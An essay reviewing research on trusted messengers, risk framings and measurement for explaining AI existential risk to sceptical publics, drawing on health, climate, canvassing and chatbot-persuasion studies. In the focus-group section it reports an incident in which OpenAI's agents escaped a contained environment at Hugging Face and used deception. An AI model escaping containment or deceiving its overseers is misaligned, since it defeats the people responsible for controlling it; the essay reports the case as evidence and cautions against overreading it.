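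Speakers with camera experience still need preparation. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want the work shut down. Organisations should check a speaker's past statements before hiring them, and any training should cover what speakers must never say, even as a joke or a hypothetical.

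Climate Outreach, a British charity, offers a more developed model that begins with the audience. For the original version of its main project, Britain Talks Climate, it used a survey of 10,385 people to sort the public into seven groups by their values rather than their age or income. It then worked out what each group cares about and whom it trusts, published the results as a free toolkit, and trained people to use it. Users of the work range from local councils to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This uptake is evidence that communicators find the work useful, but it doesn't measure how many listeners changed their views.

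The *Public Opinion Briefing* (2026) from CaSE, which campaigns for British science, supports matching speakers to audiences. Participants generally trusted researchers to talk about research because of their expertise, but recognised that researchers might be biased. Some wanted to hear from people in their own community or "more like them". A single national list of trusted speakers would not meet the needs of those participants.

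In 2026 a communications specialist with more than ten years' experience in climate work proposed an AI safety equivalent of Climate Outreach. The organisation would ask the existing British value groups about AI, find out whom each group trusts on the subject and test different ways of describing the risks. It would then train doctors, scientists, religious leaders and other professionals to talk to sceptical adults who weren't looking for information about AI. It would give its materials away and stay non-partisan, so that bodies wary of campaign groups could use them.

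The proposal became a project called Common Signals. Its founder, who was new to AI safety, asked people in the field to point out mistakes. Before the project had trained any speakers, the founder predicted modest results, with opinion in the target groups shifting by a few percentage points to the low teens. That range came from research on social movements.

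## What trials in health, climate and politics show about trusted messengers

Trials on other subjects give some idea of whether local speakers could shift opinion by the few percentage points that the founder of Common Signals predicted. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who receives a message, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the message. Measuring the speaker's effect is harder because it requires another group that hears the same message from someone else. Most field trials have no such group and test a whole programme at once.

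### Barbers and blood pressure

Black men die from causes related to high blood pressure more often than any other group in the United States. Many rarely see a doctor but visit the same barber every two weeks for years. *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 319 customers of 52 Black-owned shops in Los Angeles County, all with a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) of at least 140 mm Hg.

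The researchers assigned each shop to one of two approaches. In 28 shops, barbers encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist who came to the shop. The pharmacist prescribed drugs under an agreement with the customer's doctor and adjusted them at later visits. In the other 24, barbers encouraged customers to live more healthily and see a doctor.

After six months, average systolic pressure had fallen by 27.0 mm Hg in the shops with pharmacists and by 9.3 mm Hg in the others. Adjusting for differences between the groups, such as starting pressure, raised the estimated advantage to 21.6 mm Hg (95% confidence interval 14.7 to 28.4). *Sustainability of Blood Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Blyler and colleagues, 2019) still found a difference of 20.8 mm Hg after a year, although the pharmacists had visited less often in the second six months.

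Barbers talked to customers about their health in both groups, so the 21.6 mm Hg difference mostly measures what the pharmacists added, not the effect of a trusted messenger. At six months every man in the pharmacist group was taking drugs for blood pressure, compared with 63% of the men in the other group. The barbers did less than planned, measuring blood pressure in only six of the 28 shops. Customers also received $25 for each visit to the pharmacist. Victor and colleagues think the barbers' endorsement helped, which is plausible, but measuring how much would require a trial that sends pharmacists into shops where the barber says nothing.

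An earlier trial in Dallas comes closer to testing barbers on their own. According to *Usual prevention in unusual settings*, barbers in nine shops offered blood-pressure checks and health education and put customers in touch with doctors. Systolic pressure fell by only 2.5 mm Hg more than in eight comparison shops, where barbers handed out pamphlets. Victor and colleagues attribute the small difference partly to the trial's design and partly to doctors who rarely strengthened the men's treatment. The care men received after a referral also mattered in a barber programme described in *Multilevel Interventions Demonstrate Mixed Effectiveness for Improving Blood Pressure Outcomes*, where men improved significantly if their barbers referred them to a specialist in high blood pressure, but not if they referred them to a primary care doctor.

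The Los Angeles programme needed two full-time pharmacists with special training for fewer than 150 patients. *Finding Optimal Locations for Implementing Innovative Hypertension Management Approaches* reports that nobody had yet expanded it beyond the trial.

### Doctors of the patient's own race

Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) came closer to isolating the effect of the speaker in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*. They recruited more than 1,300 Black men in Oakland, California, mostly in barbershops, and offered them a free check-up at a clinic with six Black and eight non-Black doctors. About half came, and 637 completed the study.

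Each man first saw a photograph of his randomly assigned doctor on a tablet and selected the services he wanted. The doctor's race made no difference to these choices. Each man then met the doctor, who encouraged him to accept every service, and he could change his selections. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor were 18 percentage points more likely to accept a service. The gap was 20 points for the diabetes test and 26 for the cholesterol test, both of which required a blood sample.

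The men rated Black and non-Black doctors equally highly, so perceived competence probably doesn't explain the gap. But they were more likely to talk about their own health with a Black doctor, and Alsan and colleagues think better communication explains most of the effect. With only 14 doctors, some other trait could have been partly responsible, although the result held without the most successful Black doctor and the least successful non-Black one. The doctors also used their own words, so the men didn't all hear the same message.

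The result suggests that putting a familiar kind of face on a poster may achieve little if people can't talk to that person. Before the men had met anyone, an offer of $10 raised demand for a flu vaccination by 30 percentage points, a larger increase than the Black doctors achieved for any test. The study measured what the men accepted on one day and did not follow their health afterwards.

### The same actor with and without a white coat

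In *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024) hired five Black and five White actors to read the same 40-second script about flu vaccination on video. Black actors appeared either as doctors, with a white coat and stethoscope, or as ordinary people in a short-sleeved shirt. White actors always played doctors, and in some versions they added that the medical community may have broken people's trust in the past.

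The researchers showed one video to each of 2,893 Black and White men who had no college degree and had not yet had that season's flu vaccine. The table shows the results for Black viewers. Ratings are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary, and intentions are in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Rating of speaker | Rating of message | Intention to have flu vaccine | Intention to have COVID-19 vaccine |
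|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black layperson instead of Black doctor | −0.54* | −0.08 | +1.9 | +8.8* |
| Black doctor instead of White doctor | +0.18* | +0.14* | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| White doctor who mentions broken trust instead of one who doesn't | +0.10 | +0.14* | +2.7 | +5.4 |

Viewers thought the layperson much less qualified to give medical advice but were at least as willing to follow it. They also remembered slightly more of what the layperson said. The effect was strongest among men who had never had a flu vaccine. Weeks later, men who had seen a layperson were 15 percentage points more likely than those who had seen a Black doctor to report that someone in their household had been vaccinated against flu. That figure is less reliable than the others because many participants didn't answer the second survey.

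The main flu result is weaker than the paper's title implies. None of the three changes had a clear effect on viewers' intention to get a flu vaccine. The doctor's race affected how Black viewers rated the speaker and the message but had no clear effect on what they planned to do. It made no clear difference to White viewers. Alsan and Eichmeyer also mention two earlier experiments with doctors' videos about COVID-19. In one, Black viewers looked for slightly more information after seeing a Black doctor. The other, which had a more complicated design, found no such effect.

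Expert endorsement has a mixed record too. Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents*, asked people about their worries over COVID-19 vaccines and sent them replies endorsed by most of the medical experts consulted. Most guides to persuasion recommend this approach of letting people state their doubts and having qualified people answer them. About ten days after the last message, the recipients were no more likely than a control group to have been vaccinated or to intend to be, and their beliefs about the vaccines' benefits were no more positive. A similar experiment in Italy had given better results.

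### Republicans on climate change

Climate change is a closer comparison with AI risk than blood pressure is. Nobody can deal with climate change by taking a pill, and Americans' views on it depend heavily on party.

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues spent a month showing online videos about climate change to conservative voters in two competitive congressional districts. They tailored the campaign to the audience's values, according to Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, the former Republican congressman Bob Inglis, and Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist who is also an evangelical Christian. According to *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021), surveys of 1,600 people before and after the campaign showed that Republicans' understanding of the dangers rose by several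 percentage points.

That is a respectable result for advertisements that people hadn't asked to see. But the campaign combined well-chosen speakers with a message written for the same audience, so we can't tell which mattered. The Journalist's Resource reports that the videos also convinced some Democrats, though the speakers hadn't been chosen for them. It also quotes Goldberg's team warning that people who change their beliefs don't always change their behaviour or support new policies.

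Studies of Hayhoe's lectures have the same limitation. *Changing evangelical minds on climate change* (2019) reports that students at evangelical colleges became more accepting of climate science after hearing Hayhoe speak. No secular scientist gave the same lecture to similar students, so the study can't show whether the faith she shared with the students was essential or a clear lecture would have been enough.

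In a survey experiment, Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, attributed corrections of false claims about climate change to different sources. Corrections from Republicans were the most persuasive to readers of every party, ahead even of those from scientists, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that this is because Republicans rarely take such a position and can suffer politically when they do. Inglis, for example, lost his seat in a 2010 primary after calling for action on climate change. If they are right, the corrections were persuasive because the speaker took a political risk in making them, and a Democrat who said the same thing would have had less influence on everyone.

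Later work gives reason for caution. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that attaching a party's endorsement or a scientific consensus to a correction did little good. Strangers without special standing can also have some effect. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants changed some beliefs by reading people a script on their doorsteps, though with only 158 participants the size of the effect is uncertain.

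### Conversations on the doorstep

The best-known claim that the messenger is decisive turned out to be unreliable. *When contact changes minds*, published in Science in 2014, reported that a short doorstep conversation could produce lasting support for same-sex marriage, but only if the canvasser was gay. Science retracted it the next year, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found serious irregularities in the data.

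Broockman and Kalla then ran a real test, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). In Miami, 56 canvassers visited 501 voters and talked with them for about ten minutes, either about transgender people or, in the comparison group, about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. These voters' prejudice fell, and the difference was still there three months later. Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers had an effect.

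*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2020) examined which part of a canvassing conversation changes voters' attitudes. Across three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. When canvassers used only arguments in favour of unauthorised immigrants, voters' attitudes did not change. When they also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging, attitudes improved for at least four months. The average effect was small, about 0.08 standard deviations, and achieving it required trained people to knock on many doors.

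These canvassers were strangers, so voters had no existing reason to trust them. Perhaps the canvassers earned a little trust in ten minutes by listening. Still, the experiments concerned feelings towards a group of people. Remembering being treated unfairly can make someone kinder to immigrants, but it will not help them work out whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

### Persuasion by chatbots

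Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) is harder to reconcile with the idea that people need to hear things from someone they know. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. An AI chatbot then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Many participants changed their minds when the chatbot addressed their particular evidence, even though people who suspect governments and companies of hiding the truth might seem likely to distrust a technology company's chatbot.

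It is less clear whether personal attention was responsible. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with about 1,800 participants each, in which the language model GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or school education. Some people read a general message. Others read a message tailored to their background and beliefs, had a short debate with the model, or had a "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change their minds.

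Most of these approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The tailored message and the debate did no better than the general message, and the motivational interview often did worst. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points, so any benefit from tailoring or conversation was smaller than that.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, found otherwise in three much larger experiments with 76,977 British adults. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added another 2.9. Their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which may explain part of the disagreement, since Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept theirs short. A month after the first experiment, roughly 40% of the effect remained.

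The two teams agree more closely about tailoring. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, tailoring messages with personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points. The most effective of eight strategies was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was told only to be persuasive. Imitating the doorstep canvassers worked worse than that basic instruction. This doesn't contradict Broockman and Kalla, because a chatbot can't tell a true story from its own life.

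When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to have come from making so many claims. People who rely on a long list of alarming incidents run a similar risk, particularly if they are new to the subject and can't tell which incidents are well documented.

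None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a trusted person making the same case. They show that people can change their minds without a trusted messenger, but such a messenger might have had a larger effect. The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid. A sceptic who wouldn't spend nine minutes on the subject for a stranger might do so for a friend.

The name attached to a message can still matter. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed social media posts to 2,049 American users and put warning labels on the false ones. The labels named fact-checkers, other users, the platform or an AI tool as their source. All four reduced trust in the false posts. The AI label did slightly better than the others, but only among people who distrusted news organisations. This suggests that a source can gain influence by not belonging to an institution that the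 audience distrusts. However, the sample was younger and more liberal than the country, and the experiment took place in May 2023, when few people had much experience of AI.

### What carries over to AI risk

In the health trials, people could act on what they heard almost at once, by taking a drug or having a test, and researchers could count how many did. Someone who becomes worried about AI has no comparable step to take, so a speaker's influence will show mainly in what people believe and which policies they support. When researchers measured opinions on climate and politics, messages usually moved them by only a few points. A campaign about AI will therefore not produce results on the scale of those in the Los Angeles barbershops.

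The barbershop trials may be more useful as a guide to organising an event. In Dallas, barbers sent customers elsewhere for help and achieved little, whereas in Los Angeles the specialist was in the shop. A union safety representative who tells members to read about AI at home is doing roughly what the Dallas barbers did. Questioning an AI researcher in front of the members would be closer to the Los Angeles approach. The comparison is loose, because the drugs caused most of the improvement in Los Angeles, and no explanation of AI risk is as reliable as a blood-pressure drug.

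Expert disagreement is a bigger obstacle. The barbers and doctors passed on advice that nearly the whole medical profession accepts, so a customer who trusted them was likely to benefit. The doorstep script on climate change could also cite a scientific consensus. There is no such consensus on AI risk, so a trusted speaker could be equally persuasive and wrong, either overstating the risk or understating it.

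It therefore makes more sense to judge a speaker on AI by whether listeners understood the argument than by whether they accepted it. Most of the trials did not measure understanding. The closest evidence is Alsan and Eichmeyer's finding that viewers recalled two simple facts about a vaccine slightly better after hearing from a layperson than from a doctor.

People may be easier to influence on a new subject. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which voters responded more to information about candidates they knew less about. But an opinion formed from one talk may not survive a good talk from the other side. Political conflict can also weaken a message. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* describes an experiment in which politicising the science undermined the effect that a statement about scientific consensus had on nearly all partisans. AI still divides the American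 parties less than climate change does, so audiences may be more open now than in a few years.

The most promising idea for speakers whom the audience has reason to distrust comes from the White doctors who mentioned broken trust. Black viewers rated their message about as highly as the same message from a Black doctor. An engineer from an AI company could likewise begin by saying that technology companies have often exaggerated what their products can do, and that listeners are right to be suspicious. A cheap test would be to film the same engineer with and without that admission, show each version to people who think the warnings are hype, and ask them to explain the argument in their own words.

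## Which risks and examples to open with, and how to measure the effect

Even a trusted speaker has to decide what to talk about first, such as human extinction, lost jobs, a chatbot that harmed a child, or an AI system that did something its makers didn't want. Researchers and campaigners have tested many of these openings. Most measured whether people became more worried or more willing to act, and very few checked whether people could explain the argument afterwards.

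### Which risks make people willing to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message scores about zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

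Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did well and performed similarly, which suggests that the exact wording mattered less. Weapons did moderately well, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. The claim in the paper's summary that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is overstated, because it was worst or second worst in most groups but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

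A forced choice ranks messages without measuring how strong any of them is. People have to pick a most and a least compelling message even if they would sign a petition about any of the six themes, or about none of them. Extinction's last place therefore doesn't mean that talking about it puts people off. One odd message can also lower a whole theme's score. The mental health theme's average rose to about zero once the researchers left out a message in which someone said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real.

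Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, argue that campaigners should mobilise the public around everyday harms, then use that pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They suggest that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that this explanation holds for AI. *Messages, frames and messengers*, the proposal that led to Common Signals, describes their study as a single report arguing for one strategy.

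Extinction also came last in a British trial. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 adults. It reports in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that AI's environmental impact was the strongest predictor of willingness to act. A July 2026 essay by a technology founder, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, gives some of the scores: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. The scores seem to be relative to the best argument, which is set at 100, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

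The two tests gave different results on jobs, but they covered different topics. The American test had no messages about the environment, so it couldn't show whether those work better than messages about jobs. The British trial, according to the essay, did not cover children's use of AI companions. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, in which people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That may be why people often mention this worry but don't always act on it.

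More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the overall figure doesn't show which argument led people to sign. The essay also contrasts a London protest about extinction, which drew around 300 people, with a petition against one Pennsylvania data centre, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. This contrast is weak evidence because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a protest.

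Social Change Lab also has a stake in the subject. Its funding appeal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, said the research would help campaigners turn passive concern into participation, and the ZNetwork article urges readers to fight data centres. Random assignment limits how much the researchers' hopes can affect a result, but they still choose and write the arguments.

Familiar risks also work better in very short messages. Everyone knows what losing a job means, but a single sentence about extinction leaves out every step that might make it believable. In a November 2026 post in *rcc's Shortform*, rcc made this complaint about a video from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Nate Soares leads. The video says that superintelligence threatens everything we love but never defines the word or explains why. Most viewers already agree that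 extinction would be bad, so an emotional appeal on that point teaches them nothing.

### What happens when people read an argument

In an informal poll run in four rounds, two researchers asked roughly 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. Each person then read one argument and answered again.

In the first round, each argument appeared with counterarguments below it, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 kept them the same. The researchers removed the counterarguments for the main round of 500 people. This time 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same, for an average increase of about 1.3 percentage points. Removing the counterarguments probably caused the reversal, but may not account for all of it, because the two rounds used different people.

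Campaigners still have reason to present the other side, even though this might suggest that hiding it would help them. A listener who has heard only one side can't say fairly where they disagree, and will probably hear the counterarguments from someone else.

The poll also showed some people a fake argument, which said that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, under a heading that presented this as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. It was rated third most compelling, ahead of most of the real arguments, but was among the worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. One participant rated a different argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Asking an audience whether a talk was compelling therefore reveals very little about how it changed their views.

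The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. It apparently gave people the impression that experts put the risk at around 5%, so those who had started higher had a reason to lower their estimates. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons marked with ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider, perhaps because the buttons made very low answers seem normal.

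Longer material has sometimes changed people's views more. In a before-and-after study, 500 American and Dutch adults read a news article or watched a video about AI and extinction. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. The study had no comparison group, so part of the increase could have come from asking people about extinction twice and making the study's purpose obvious. Wilson reports in *Effective AI Outreach* that short explainers raised concern and support for regulation in a pilot with 100 people. Wilson wants a mass movement on AI risk and treats the result as evidence that one is achievable.

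Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, measured several beliefs separately. They gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe.

Participants in Hou and colleagues' study did not clearly become more worried about humans losing control of AI, which is the central claim in most arguments for existential risk. The study judged each change with a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are if views changed with how likely they are if views stayed the same. The factor was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society, but the result for loss of control was inconclusive. A speaker could see an audience turn against AI and assume it had accepted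 the argument, when it had only formed a worse general impression.

The result for safety testing is also weaker than it looks. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the answers may have become more doubtful because the questions changed rather than because of the reading. They used the same wording both times for the question about society.

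The main experiment, with another 718 people, compared neutral explanations of AI with and without humanlike language, such as saying that a model "thinks". This language had little or no immediate effect on readers' views. The result suggests that the content of an explanation matters more than an occasional human verb, though speakers have other reasons to avoid saying that AI "hates us".

### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face break-in

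In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script, to show their reactions from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the script changed between the rounds.

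The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the break-in at Hugging Face.

The new script told how OpenAI's agents had got out of the closed environment meant to contain them and used deception along the way.

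Engagious reports that this story had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The first groups had dismissed future dangers as fearmongering, but the second groups found them plausible after hearing the story. The change makes sense for people who see warnings as marketing, because the break-in happened to another company and embarrassed the one that caused it.

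The firm does not publish the scores or the number of people in each group. It also changed other parts of the script at the same time. The second version admitted that AI risk can sound like science fiction, which may have made some doubters more receptive. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users had not accepted about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The second round also took place after several more weeks of news. Any of these differences could have contributed to the improvement.

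Small groups are still useful for finding problems. If one listener in four would stumble over a phrase, a group of ten has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of including at least one who does. But ten people are too few to tell whether the phrase would confuse a quarter of the public or half of it. They also hear one another, so one confident participant can change what the others say. The Engagious groups are good evidence that executives' warnings can fail with conservatives and that a real incident can make people listen, but not of how many conservatives would respond that way.

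A speaker who uses the break-in should say that it doesn't show that AI systems want power for its own sake, or that people couldn't stop a more capable one. Engagious found that the story reminded people of *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some of the audience may imagine an ending that didn't happen.

In the first round, participants favoured six specific policies for regulating AI whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included compulsory incident reporting and a way to switch off AI in a crisis. A campaign seeking only those policies may not need to explain existential risk.

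### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views before and after the event.

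About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it. The table divides the audience by how much they said they had already heard about the arguments, and leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

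| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. That is possible, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

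The audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, it put the risk at about 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People at Harvard were also told to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised their answers. People who think the subject is hype were unlikely to spend an evening on a book with that title. Any who came but left early would be missing from the results, which exclude everyone who completed only the first survey.

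The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk or answered the questions twice without hearing one. Some people may have raised their estimates because they knew what the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Soares co-wrote the paper, so he helped to analyse and describe the effect of his own talk. He and Kestin discuss most of these limitations and have put a recording of the event online.

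Another problem is that Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People surprised by the talk might have decided they had known only a little beforehand, while people who heard nothing new might have called themselves experts. That could produce some of the pattern in the table even if actual newcomers and experts had reacted alike.

Newcomers' confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares interpret rising confidence as a sign of greater clarity. But people often feel they have understood an explanation when they haven't, and nobody asked the audience to explain the argument. After an hour with one side's best speaker and a good interviewer, newcomers may have become more certain without being better informed.

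### Bait and switch

If people respond more readily to lost jobs or threats to children, a speaker might begin there and move on to extinction. One objection is that this is a bait and switch, and would confirm the suspicion of listeners who already think AI warnings are a sales technique.

Some advocates do describe the approach in ways that invite the objection. Engagious planned from the start to win credibility by talking about people's present concerns, then use that credibility to introduce catastrophic risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says of the people fighting data centres, "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones." A farmer who joined one of those fights to protect a well might feel used on reading that.

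The best argument for starting with present harms is that they share some remedies with existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that a chatbot implicated in a suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and clearer liability, all of which could also apply to more dangerous systems. They accept that the public might lose interest once chatbots have age limits. The essay includes a similar example, Britain's Online Safety Act, which went far beyond the harm to one teenager that had helped prompt it.

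Some evidence also suggests that worry about one harm from AI can spread to AI in general. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that people who read about AI's energy use became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity in general, by about 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100. This helps a campaign that needs supporters, but it is much less helpful for explaining the risk of losing control of AI, because people can become gloomier about AI without learning any reason why that might happen.

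People with different fears about AI can form an honest coalition if they want the same law and know each other's reasons. But someone explaining existential risk needs the listener to follow an argument, and evidence about one danger may have no bearing on another. A data centre that drains a river is a real problem, but it isn't evidence that humans could lose control of AI.

Using this approach honestly means saying at the start where the conversation is going. A speaker could say, "I want to talk about what AI is doing to jobs here, because it worries me. Then I'd like to explain why some people think we could lose control of AI altogether. That's a separate claim, and you may not believe it." The listener can then object early, or ask to hear about the second subject first. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, likewise tells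 readers to talk "candidly" about their concerns with friends, family and colleagues.

A speaker who opens with a present harm also has to care about it for its own sake. They can check by asking themselves if they would still care about it if someone proved that AI could never escape human control. If not, they should start with the subject they came to discuss. A parent who asks for help with a chatbot that frightened their child shouldn't have to sit through a talk on extinction to get it.

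It helps to choose a harm that is connected to the larger argument. A companion chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm, despite its maker's efforts to prevent this, is a small example of a company failing to control its product. Job automation can lead to a discussion of how people gradually hand over decisions. Environmental damage did best in the British trial, but it has the weakest connection to loss of control, so it may be one of the worst subjects for an explanation even though it is the strongest for a petition.

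Sometimes it is best to open with existential risk itself. If a friend at dinner has already called it hype, changing the subject to data centres would look like an evasion.

### How to test a new explanation

Nobody appears to have published a randomised study in which different speakers give the same explanation of existential risk from AI. The case for trusted messengers on this subject therefore depends on polls, trials about other subjects, and judgement.

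Brodeur and colleagues came closest. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news about AI and the environment, bad news, or nothing. The news came from either a scientist or a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, bad news lowered people's rating of AI's environmental effect by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a news outlet. Good news raised the rating by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. The source made a clear difference to only one of many outcomes, people's interest in buying a fridge with AI. But the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, and the participants had no personal connection with either source. A pastor or an old friend might still make a difference, particularly on a claim that is harder to believe.

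A good test starts with conversations. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research that began and ended with short one-to-one interviews, in which people answered questions before and after hearing a new way of describing AI. Ten interviews will usually reveal a confusing word or a missing step, which is much cheaper to fix before recruiting thousands of people.

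A researcher could film a warehouse safety representative and an AI executive separately reading the same script, then randomly assign each participant to watch one of these films or a third about something unrelated, such as AI in music. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the speaker, and comparing them with the third would show the effect of hearing the explanation.

The participants should include many people who think the warnings are marketing, since the explanation is for them. The researcher could find them by asking about AI companies' motives among questions on other subjects. The researcher should also preregister the trial by publishing the main measure and the planned analysis before collecting any data. Otherwise, a researcher who measures 20 outcomes can report whichever one showed an effect.

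The study should mainly measure whether people understand the argument, separately from whether they agree with it. The researcher could ask, "Explain as fairly as you can why some people think AI could escape human control, and then give the best reason to doubt it." Two people who don't know which film the participant saw would mark the answer against a list of the main steps in the argument. The participant would say how likely they think the danger is and how far they trust the speaker only after giving this answer.

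In an invented example, 60% of the people who saw one film agree that the danger is serious, but only 20% can explain why anyone thinks so. After another film, 50% agree and 45% can explain why. A campaign might prefer the first film, but the second explains the danger better, even if many of the people who understood the explanation remain unconvinced.

Actions need to be measured separately from knowledge and opinions. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this in a preregistered experiment about AI and the economy with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They recorded what people knew, what they expected, which policies they wanted and whether they signed real petitions on Change.org.

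Researchers should also check for unwanted effects. In the British trial, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act, so a campaign could easily decide to provoke more of it. In April 2026, according to Transformer, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol-bomb attack on Sam Altman's house. He had reportedly written online about existential risk. One case doesn't show how a ten-minute film affects most people, but researchers can at least ask viewers whether they feel hopeless or think violence would be justified.

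The analysis should include people who fail the comprehension test. If more of the weakest readers fail on a harder text, excluding them will make that text look better than it is. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test. That made sense for their question, but it removed 25 of the 200 people who read one description of language models and 38 of the 200 who read the other.

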